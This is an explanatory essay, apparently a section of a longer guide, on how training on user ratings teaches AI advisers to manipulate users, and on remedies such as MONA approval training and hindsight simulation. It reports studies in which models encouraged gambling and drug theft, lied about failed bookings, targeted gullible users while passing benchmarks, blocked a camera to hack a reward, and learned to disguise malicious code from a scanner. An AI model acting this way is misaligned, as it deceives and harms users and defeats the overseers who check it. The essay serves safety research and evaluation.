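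| Setting | What the simulated user brought | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful habit, such as gambling, and a wish for approval | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, when the booking tool had failed | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user to try it |
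| Politics | A question that hinted at the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In each round of training, the model held many conversations, and the researchers kept the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to adjust the model toward the good examples and away from the bad ones, then collected new conversations with the adjusted model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction suggested taking medication from her workplace to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

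The advice setting comes closest to rewarding later outcomes. After the first reply, the simulated user decided whether to try the harmful activity. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who tried it enjoyed it, which could raise their rating of the next reply. Because the researchers selected whole conversations by average rating and trained on every reply in them, the first reply got credit for the second rating. The model learned to steer the user toward the activity. However, the outcome came only one turn later, and the researchers acknowledge that the enjoyment was unrealistic.

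#### Targeting a few vulnerable users

In the therapy setting, the researchers next divided users into "gameable" ones, who gave high ratings for harmful encouragement, and others, who preferred honest help. Notes about each user contained hints about which group they were in, such as a description of them as easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm with those users and behave properly with the rest.

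The model could also use a hint unrelated to gullibility. When gameable users liked red and the others blue, it learned to tell them apart by colour, and learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their replies. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

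A laptop adviser could similarly learn to reassure only those customers who accept reassurance. The operator's spot checks would then mostly sample customers who received good advice. Standard tests could miss the problem too, because training often left scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. A model's stated reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers let a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

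#### Safety training and a judge model

Mixing ordinary safety examples into every round reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. It also improved the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

Filtering the training data worked better. Before training, the researchers discarded conversations that another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged harmful. They tried having it judge with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

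In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The judge missed many of these nudges, even though it could see the failed booking and had been told that the user couldn't. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the overt harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. A judge that reads each transcript seems most useful against behaviour that looks bad in the transcript, and lowering a user's expectations often doesn't look bad.

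#### What follows for a 30-day questionnaire

The experiment is good evidence that optimizing for a rating can teach a model to manipulate users and to target those who reward manipulation. The team got similar results with a second training method and with Gemma-2, a family of Google models, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on feedback led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. An independent replication with today's larger models would add more evidence than rerunning the same code.

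The evidence about delayed reports is indirect, because the users were simulated and rated each reply immediately. Training over as many as ten turns became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not significantly greater than with one or two. With a real month's delay, a user who turned up without a ticket would know that the booking was a lie and would rate the lie poorly. But a month would also give the adviser time to change what the user expects and remembers.

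Williams and colleagues call the behavior they observed "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to the user. Their models mostly exploited tastes that the simulated users already had. Getting a user to lower a standard or see a past month differently changes the user's judgment, and the experiment didn't test whether training would teach a model to do this.

### Ability, tendency and training

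Studies of real people show that language models can change beliefs and behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro discussed public policy, finance or health with participants while pursuing a hidden goal. In one condition, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side. The model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour, including in tasks that involved committing money.

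This is evidence of ability, though the measure also counts people whom the model persuaded with honest arguments. It is weaker evidence of tendency, because in both conditions the model had a hidden goal that an ordinary adviser wouldn't have. The researchers found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed. An operator who counts manipulative phrases in the adviser's messages therefore can't infer how far the adviser is moving its ratings. A smaller study of 120 people, *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), found that manipulative framing changed trust and compliance, but it used messages designed to manipulate.

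The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes Claude. It used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to the model. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At least moderate potential for one of these problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, so a model that gives life advice needs closer monitoring than one that gives advice about laptops. Often the user sought validation and the model supplied it, which is a problem even if the model wasn't trying to influence anyone.

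The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings were still above average when users had taken on false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted, or judged something, against their own values. Some users in this second group had sent a message that Claude drafted and then told Claude that the words weren't really theirs. Their ratings are low partly because the classifier looked for expressions of regret when identifying these cases.

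This split suggests that a later rating is worth waiting for when events show the user that the advice was bad, as when a drafted message starts a quarrel. If the user never finds out that a belief is false, the rating after a month may be as high as the one at the end of the chat. But Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when the user voiced it in the same conversation. They didn't ask anyone weeks later, so they can't tell how often a thumbs-up was followed by regret.

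In a separate test, the same team checked whether a typical *preference model*, a model trained to predict which reply people prefer, favours disempowering replies. They took up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and kept the one the model scored highest. Choosing from more replies didn't much change how often the one they kept was disempowering. Signals built from immediate preferences therefore don't always strongly favour such replies, even where raw thumbs-up ratings do.

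No study described here has directly tested whether training on delayed reward leads a model to shape users' reports. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same kinds of conversation, one on end-of-chat ratings and the other on ratings collected weeks later. Researchers would then compare how each copy affects what users expect and remember. For now, the case that delayed reward has this effect rests on the model's incentive to shape reports, the simulated experiments, and the evidence that people's reports can be influenced.

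### Testing the questionnaire

An operator can at least measure how much its adviser changes users' ratings. On day 30, it schedules a ten-minute chat with the adviser for every user in the test. It sends the questionnaire to a random half of them just before the chat and to the other half just after, without letting the adviser know which half a user is in. The chat can't change how the past month went, so a difference between the two groups' average ratings comes from the chat's effect on how users rate that month.

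The adviser can raise ratings without manipulating users, by fixing a problem or cheering them up. The operator should therefore repeat the test with the model from before outcome training, as with the withheld forecasts. If the trained model's chats raise ratings more, someone should read them to find out how. If individual ratings typically vary by about 1.2 points around the average, detecting a shift of 0.2 points takes roughly 580 users in each half.

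This test misses anything the adviser did in the first chat. To catch lowered expectations, the operator can ask users before and after that chat how well they expect the month to go and what would make it a good one. Expectations should also fall when an adviser gives an honest warning, so the operator needs independent records, such as export times, to tell whether the warning was accurate. The operator can also quote each user's first description of a good month in the final questionnaire, which makes a change of standard easier to see.

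To check whether the users who reply are representative, a person can ask the same question of a random sample of those who didn't. If the sampled users are much less satisfied than those who replied, the average from the original replies is too high. If that gap has grown since outcome training began, the adviser may be learning to make unhappy users less likely to reply.

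## Replacing outcomes with an overseer's forecast

Such tests measure how far the adviser has shaped its own ratings. The operator can also remove the adviser's incentive to shape those ratings by never training on them. Instead, an overseer reads the advice as soon as the adviser gives it and forecasts how useful it will be, and that forecast becomes the reward. The forecast takes the coming month into account as far as the overseer can foresee it, but what actually happens that month doesn't affect the reward.

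### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this approach in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of his essay, describes an agent called Arthur and a human called Hugh, whom Christiano calls the *overseer*. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

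No other way of choosing actions would earn higher ratings from Hugh, but Arthur can still choose badly. In chess, for example, Hugh may not see why the best move is good. An optimal agent would make that move and Hugh would like the result, while Arthur makes the move that looks best to Hugh beforehand.

### Adding a forecast to a short-sighted objective

Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, while myopic optimization keeps only r₁, the reward for the present action. MONA adds A₁, the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task:

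r₁ + A₁

The overseer gives this forecast, called *non-myopic approval*, without observing the real outcome. The agent can learn to take a step whose benefit comes much later, provided the overseer can predict that benefit. Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-reward" in their post introducing the method. They contrast it with foresight via optimization, in which training finds whatever early actions lead to later reward, whether or not anyone understands why.

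The change to the training code is small. The program collects complete runs as usual, cuts them into one-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward and makes an ordinary update.

Suppose a technician reads each of the laptop adviser's chats and forecasts, from 1 to 5, how well the recommended machine will do the user's work. The technician gives the heavy laptop a 4 and the slim one a 2, whether or not the adviser suggests testing the slim one on ten-second clips. Under the 30-day rating, the two-chat hack described earlier scored 5 and candid advice scored 4. Under the technician's forecasts, the hack scores 2 and candid advice scores 4, so training favours candid advice. The technician doesn't need to realise that short clips will hide the overheating, as long as they see no particular benefit in the suggestion.

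Scoring every step does not by itself provide this protection. In *process supervision*, people or models score each step, but training often still maximizes the total score over the whole run. The models in the ordinary arms of the test-writing and loan experiments were trained this way, and both learned to hack. An operator whose supplier mentions process supervision should therefore ask whether later scores count toward earlier steps.

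### What the theorem says

The path test for instrumental control incentives gives a short proof of how MONA changes an agent's incentives. In Farquhar and colleagues' diagram, an action affects the current state, which determines the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent therefore has an incentive to control all three. It has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because no path runs from them to anything that counts toward the action's score. Under ordinary training, the agent has an incentive to control the current state and reward and all later ones.

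The proof depends on the overseer giving approval without waiting for results. If the technician checks how the month went before scoring the first chat, the reward again depends on the month's results. The theorem also covers only the training updates. If the company trains several advisers with MONA and launches the one with the best 30-day ratings, that choice is an outer loop of the kind that undid myopia in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

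Two further proofs concern MONA's performance, as judged by the measured reward. If the overseer's approval equals the reward that an optimal policy would go on to collect, MONA produces an optimal policy. If it equals the reward that some expert would go on to collect, MONA produces a policy at least as good as the expert's, whereas perfect imitation would only match it. But when an agent can hack the measured reward, the optimal policy may be to hack it, and approval based on that policy would teach the agent to do so. Safety therefore depends on having an overseer whose forecasts assume honest work, which the proofs don't guarantee.

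### The camera gridworld

The test-writing and loan tasks had only two steps each. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated world that Stuart Armstrong had proposed in 2015. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points along the row toward the hole.

The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. Each episode lasts at most 50 steps and ends early if the camera sees a box go in, so an agent that leaves the camera unblocked earns only one reward. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the blocking box for a second reward.

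To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed a policy that pushes in exactly one box as efficiently as possible. They set the approval for each action to the value of the resulting position under that policy. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because a policy that stops after one box gains nothing from it.

The grid is small enough to compute the best behaviour exactly for any optimization horizon, and the researchers tried horizons from 1 step to the full 50. Under MONA, which here means exact approval with a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the trick took few steps and eventually from most of the others. It switched once the horizon covered the steps from blocking the camera to the second reward.

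#### A worse overseer

The researchers then added random errors to the approval. With a poor forecast and a short horizon, the agent often failed to get any box into the hole. A longer horizon compensated for the errors because the agent could find its own way to the reward. Even with large errors, some horizons produced good performance without hacking. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan that these horizons ranged from about 5 to 15 steps. As the errors grew, the shortest horizon that worked became longer, because the agent needed more steps to make up for bad advice. The longest one barely changed, because the hack still required about the same number of steps.

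Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon before it could do the task. It still hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.9 when a box was worth 1. An inaccurate forecast can therefore lead to more hacking than no forecast.

Lindner acknowledges that random errors are a mild test. A hack usually takes a particular series of actions, and random mistakes are unlikely to reward all of them. A real overseer's mistakes, however, follow patterns. For example, if the laptop technician always overrates slim machines from one manufacturer, training will push the AI toward those machines. Lindner thinks the important question is whether any such bias rewards the first steps of a hack, and he regards it as open.

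In further versions of the experiment, the hack was harder because the agent had to block the camera with two or three boxes instead of one, and longer horizons stayed safe. In practice, a designer doesn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

They also trained neural networks on the task with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Networks trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera, while those trained with MONA learned the intended behaviour. In one variant, they started with a network that already hacked every time, and MONA removed the behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This shows that MONA does more than keep an agent from finding the hack.

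#### An overseer that has to learn

An exact overseer is available only because the researchers could compute the right behaviour. Nathan Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a preprint from March 2026, tried replacing it with one that learns from examples. Heath first took the results for the neural networks from the data that Google DeepMind had released. The first two rows of this table are therefore a check of the published figures, not a new training run:

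| Training | Hacked | Did what was intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer consisted of two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In Heath's best run with a calibrated version of this overseer (last row), the agent never hacked but rarely did the task.

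This is a small, unreviewed pilot by one independent researcher. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last row is only weak evidence of safety. Longer training might have produced good behaviour or brought the hacking back. Somebody had also labelled which behaviour counted as hacking, an advantage that a real overseer may lack. The pilot does show that a forecast can be too weak to teach the task, a problem that did not appear with the exact overseer.

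### What to ask the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce the approval. In the most cautious, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action if it would help. This limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. In the version they expect to be right in many cases, the overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. The agent can then learn plans that the overseer would recognise as good but wouldn't have thought of. An overseer can also delegate the forecast to a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result.

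Better forecasts can make an overseer less safe. Filan points out that the danger arises when an overseer foresees a plan's high score but misses the trick behind it, and so rewards the first step of the hack. An overseer who can't foresee the score has no reason to approve the plan, and one who also sees the trick will disapprove. Lindner agrees, though he expects this to be rare when a person thinks the plan through. He worries more about prediction markets. In the loan task, for example, traders might notice that a summary hinted at the applicant's nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the price was high.

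The wording of the question therefore matters a great deal. If the operator asks the technician to forecast the user's 30-day rating, the technician may realise that the clip test will help keep the user content, and forecast a 5. The adviser then learns the hack from the forecast, just as it would have from the rating. If the operator instead asks how well the machine will export video, the same technician would give it a 2.

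The operator may also want to improve the technician's forecasts by comparing them with what users later report. This is a sensible way to check the forecasts, but training the forecaster on the reports can bring back the original problem. If clip tests have raised past ratings, a forecaster trained on those ratings will learn to approve of clip tests.

### Choosing the size of a step

MONA removes the incentive to spread a hack over several steps, so its effect depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole month of chats, MONA does nothing to stop the adviser from using the first chat to prepare for the last. Making each sentence a step leaves the overseer little to judge, and the adviser can then learn very little that takes planning.

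Lindner's rule is to choose the largest step in which the system could neither do catastrophic harm nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. He suggests letting an agent work for an hour and judging whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. Farquhar and colleagues add that the overseer must be able to judge a step accurately. The laptop adviser can do only limited harm, so the size of its steps depends more on what the overseer can judge.

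An operator can measure that constraint by collecting conversations in which an expert has already found the faults, cutting them into pieces of different lengths, and having the overseer score each piece. The longest piece that the overseer still scores reliably is an upper limit on the step size. The actual step should be shorter, because a trained adviser will produce faults that the old conversations didn't contain.

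In the discussion of the post, Rohin Shah, another of the researchers, suggested that one step for an agent that uses a computer might cover a hundred small actions, such as clicks. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of a step, such as the page a click opened, because this should be safe and would prevent silly mistakes. If an overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, it can approve going back at the next step, so the agent wastes a little time but still books the table.

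### Optimizing over M steps

A designer can also keep the step small and let training look a few steps ahead. If M is the number of steps whose rewards count, the objective becomes:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴹ⁻¹r_M + A_M

The last term is the overseer's forecast for the M-th step, which covers everything after that step. When M is 1, the objective is MONA's. When M reaches the end of the task, nothing is left to forecast, and the objective is the same as in ordinary training. Unlike a discount factor, M sets a sharp cutoff. A reward 20 steps away keeps about 12% of its value when γ is 0.9, but is left out of the sum when M is 5.

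That reward can still have an indirect effect once M is above 1. A reward at step 7 can influence what the agent learns to do at step 4, and the action at step 4 affects the rewards that count toward step 1. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict but think it's probably milder than the effect of optimizing for the later reward directly.

Increasing M usually makes an agent both more capable and more likely to hack, but there are exceptions. Lindner gave Filan an example in which an agent chooses between two paths with these rewards:

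| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

Without discounting or approval, an agent with M = 1 takes the upper path, because 1 is more than −1. With M = 2, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. With M = 3, it takes the upper path again. An agent can start a long hack by chance in the same way, if the first steps of the hack give high reward on their own. The researchers looked for assumptions that would rule this out and found none they were happy with. A short horizon therefore removes the reason to look for long hacks, but there is no proof that the agent won't find one by chance.

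### Good strategies that nobody foresees

MONA's main drawback is the one Christiano saw in 2014. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made it difficult or impossible for AlphaGo to learn move 37, its baffling move against Lee Sedol. An overseer scoring the move beforehand would probably have marked it down.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts this move is the best example. Lee Sedol thought hard about it when he returned to the board, and the commentators found it unusual but seemed to follow the idea. A top player asked to judge the move might have given it a fair score. Filan thinks some of the opening moves that Go programs introduced are better examples, because people saw their point only after playing out about ten more moves. He proposes training a Go program with approval from a program of strong amateur strength, to see how much stronger than its overseer it becomes.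 That would measure the playing strength lost by training on approval instead of outcomes much better than arguing over one move.

There is some reason to expect the student to do well. People can often judge things they couldn't have produced, and Lindner says he regularly recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he couldn't have thought of it. The loan experiment also gives some support, because the agent's decisions improved during training even though the agent and the overseer started as the same model. But the agent also received the correct loan decisions as feedback, so the improvement didn't come from the overseer alone.

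For advice, MONA's disadvantage depends on whether anyone can forecast the result. A technician can tell from a specification sheet that a laptop will overheat, but nobody can tell from a transcript whether a particular person will be glad to have left their job. An overseer asked to forecast that may reward whatever sounds wise. Outcome reward is most attractive for this kind of advice, and MONA's disadvantage is greatest, because only later events show whether the advice was good.

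### Hacks that fit within one step

MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. An assistant can flatter within one reply, so a rater who likes flattery will teach it under MONA just as under ordinary training. Lindner told Filan that reinforcement learning from human feedback, as companies usually do it, is already close to MONA because it optimizes one response at a time. If an operator's assistant is trained on ratings of single replies, the myopic half of the method is therefore probably in place, but the raters may not be considering each reply's longer-term effects.

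In the test-writing task, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the stored answer. The model can do this in a single step, and a penalty for long code kept it from increasing the model's reward. A reviewer can spot such code quickly, but an adviser that lowers a user's expectations in a single chat may be harder to catch.

The agent also keeps an incentive to persuade the overseer, as the theorem makes explicit. Letting the adviser explain its recommendation can help the technician understand an unfamiliar idea, but it also lets the adviser argue for a bad one. A commenter on the post asked whether training would produce actions that look good to the judge and accomplish nothing. Another replied that it's easier to mislead someone about the result of a task that takes weeks than about one step of it. That comparison seems right, but it leaves open how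 often a judge will be misled about a single step, which the two language-model experiments didn't measure.

The method also relies on the overseer rating honest first steps slightly higher than the first steps of a hack. If both get the same score, training favours neither, and the model's existing habits determine which it takes. The researchers had not asked the rater in the test-writing task to reward thorough tests, but Lindner suspects that it slightly favoured them anyway and that this helped keep the model honest. They never ran the experiment with a rater that judged only correctness.

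### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) predates MONA but applies to it. He argues that an overseer who could give perfect approval could also give a perfect reward, so the difficulty of specifying what we want remains. Approval also makes the overseer's job harder in one respect, because the overseer has to work out the consequences of a plan, which an ordinary agent would do for itself.

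Defenders of myopic training largely accept this but point out that no feedback is perfect, and that the two kinds fail differently. Suppose an agent gets a reward for every berry it collects. Over a long horizon, a small flaw in that reward can make it worthwhile to seize all the land where berries grow. Approval would teach the same thing only if the overseer looked at the plan and approved of it. Ngo could answer that an overseer who notices the plan can also give it a low reward under ordinary training. Defenders reply that people are better at judging an action in front of them than at writing a reward that covers every case.

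This defence works well against plans that look outrageous. It gives less comfort about the laptop adviser, whose worst habits look like reassurance.

Ngo also argues that short-sighted training doesn't prevent manipulation. As Filan retells his example, an AI is writing a book and the overseer reads the first paragraph. The overseer imagines that the finished book will sell well and approves, without realising that it will sell because it is effective propaganda for AI. The approval depends on the imagined outcome, so withholding the real one doesn't stop the AI from being rewarded for manipulation.

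Lindner concedes that a manipulative policy could score best even under myopic training, but thinks training is unlikely to produce one. The example starts with a system that already plans to mislead people, whereas training proceeds by small changes, each of which has to look better to the overseer than the last. Filan replies with a case in which small changes are enough. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make a slightly intoxicating one. The overseer expects to feel good and give it a high score later, so gives it a high score now, and the next version is a little stronger. Lindner doesn't object to the scenario, but blames the overseer for using an imagined future score instead of judging whether that future is good. He says that avoiding this is the central problem in designing approval, and he has no general solution.

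Both sides also accept that myopic training needn't produce a myopic system. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes a single action to commit its later selves to its own goals. Carlsmith argues that a system is more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode when designers train it for long-term goals, whether they use long episodes or short ones meant to produce long-term planning. MONA's approval is meant to produce such planning, so MONA gives up some of the protection that a purely short-sighted agent would provide in return for an agent that can do useful work.

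### Whether to use it yet

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for 2025 systems. They thought developers could still notice and patch reward hacks, and advised improving monitoring first. In the discussion of the post, Shah wrote that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time, let alone the multi-step kind.

The cheating that METR and OpenAI reported in 2026 has weakened the second of these reasons. The first still has some force because much of that cheating was easy to see, but it is uncertain how long that will last. Monitoring can also make matters worse if developers train on what the monitor finds. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is supposed to make money and discovers that it can send out malicious code, which a scanner catches. If ordinary training then penalizes the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the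 code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would reward compressing the code only if doing so looked useful to the overseer.

They therefore said that even for current systems, MONA may be worth its drawbacks if a developer can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They also warned against using a monitor's verdict as part of the reward in full-horizon training, unless the developer can tolerate a model that hides its reasoning.

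The evidence for the method itself is still thin for such a decision. The researchers had wanted to test it on realistic agents, but found multi-step training of language models too difficult when they began. Lindner told Filan that he expected such training had since become much easier, and that realistic tests were the follow-up he most wanted to see. Shah said the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would take it up. An operator who wants to try MONA on an adviser can start with the comparison the researchers used. The operator trains two copies of the adviser on identical step-by-step scores, lets later scores count toward earlier steps in only one of them, and judges both on a measure that neither was trained on, such as export times.

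## Scoring simulated outcomes instead of real ones

MONA's overseer reads what the adviser wrote and forecasts how the month will go, so the adviser can still gain by writing things that make the forecast more optimistic. An operator can instead have a model simulate the month and show the rater the result. The rater then judges an outcome that looks as if it has already happened, but no user has lived through it and the adviser has had no real month to influence anyone.

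*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method called *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. A person, or a language model playing one, talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as buying a laptop. A *world model*, here a language model, predicts the consequences of that decision. The evaluator sees the prediction before giving feedback, and training on that feedback proceeds as usual.

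### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates of how much a user will benefit after a conversation. The *foresight value* is the benefit the user expects, given what they now believe, and the *hindsight value* is the benefit the world model predicts. Both depend on what the user decides to do.

Suppose a month with a laptop is worth 5 if the machine copes with the user's work and 2 if it overheats. The adviser praises the slim laptop until the user is 90% sure that it will cope. The world model has the specifications and the workload, and puts the chance at 10%. The two values are:

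foresight value = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7

hindsight value = 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3

If a month with the heavy laptop is certain to be worth 4, training on foresight value favours praising the slim laptop, while training on hindsight value favours recommending the heavy one.

This works only if the assistant's words can't directly affect the world model's prediction, a requirement we can call the shielding condition. When the world model is a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The prompt then includes which laptop the user bought, but not what the adviser said about it. The adviser can still raise its score by changing what the user buys, which is its intended role, but a false claim about the laptop no longer improves the predicted month.

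This protection doesn't require an accurate world model. Liang and colleagues argue that the model's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to influence them. That seems right, but the assistant can still exploit existing mistakes. If the world model overrates slim laptops from one manufacturer, training will push the adviser toward recommending them, just as it would with a biased technician.

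Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. If the daily discount factor is γ and the simulation ends on day N, later days can account for at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible discounted total. A 30-day simulation therefore misses less than 4% of that total if γ is 0.9, but could miss up to 73% if γ is 0.99. The proof assumes that, apart from random error, the evaluator's choices depend only on the benefits they see, so it doesn't cover an evaluator whom the assistant has persuaded to want less.

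An earlier version of *RLHS* claimed that simply delaying human feedback reduces misalignment. The final version, which Liang and colleagues published in July 2026, emphasizes separating feedback from predictions that the assistant may have influenced. The later wording is safer because a real delay also gives the assistant time to influence the user, and a simulation can leave out that influence.

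### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about what to buy in an online shop, where to eat and which online course to take. Each simulated user had a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three options. The assistant had a table of each option's price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The user couldn't see the features and had to ask.

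The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open-weight models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, the world model and the evaluator. As the evaluator, it chose between two rival shops based on their service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training on each task, and another 1,000 for validation. In one version the evaluator chose straight after the conversations, and in the other it first saw some information about how the purchases had turned out.

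The researchers measured the user's actual benefit separately. A choice that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid. For example, paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell below zero. With simulated hindsight, both rose. These are the final averages for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains the assistant on fresh conversations, while DPO, a simpler method, adjusts it directly from a fixed set of comparisons:

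| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight from the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight from the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, when they would have done better to leave the shop. Hindsight simulation raised utility to slightly above zero. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because in some cases no option met the requirement and the best possible score was 0. The third row supports the claim that a rough world model is enough, since a 7-billion-parameter model predicting outcomes did almost as well as one ten times its size.

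One conversation shows where the difference came from. A customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The cheapest set on offer cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said this set was 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that was 8K.

Training with hindsight didn't remove every error. Another customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained assistant said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer got a suitable machine but overpaid, and the outcome scored 0.81. An evaluator who learns only that the racks adjust would not know that the customer overpaid.

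The restaurant and course experiments, run on Llama-3-8B, showed the same pattern. Liang and colleagues also gave standard tests to models they had trained only on shopping. On one set of tests for made-up facts, average accuracy was 0.50 after hindsight training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.44 with neither. Sycophancy, measured by how often answers shift to suit a user's stated preferences, differed less: 67% after hindsight training, 70% after immediate feedback and 69% with neither. Hindsight training seems to have made the model more truthful about facts, but it did much less to reduce its sycophancy.

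### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people in the United States. One version was trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used each model. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

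| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally before they knew the outcome. A company that collected only end-of-chat ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave better advice.

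In a separate check of the simulated evaluator, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of shops. The majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B every time, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. This is some evidence that the simulated evaluator is reliable for shopping, though ten pairs is a small sample.

The study is good evidence that seeing an outcome exposes false claims about things people can check, but weaker evidence about advice in general. The session took about five minutes, nobody spent their own money, and the researchers simply told buyers whether the item was suitable. The assistant could not talk to the buyers again before the second rating.

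### A frozen model brought the hack back

Farquhar and colleagues found that scoring an action by its simulated consequence can also cause harm. They returned to the loan task, in which a model summarizes an application without stating nationality and then decides from the summary alone. This time they trained the summary step on approval from a *frozen* model, which training never changes. The frozen model made the loan decision from the summary, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary.

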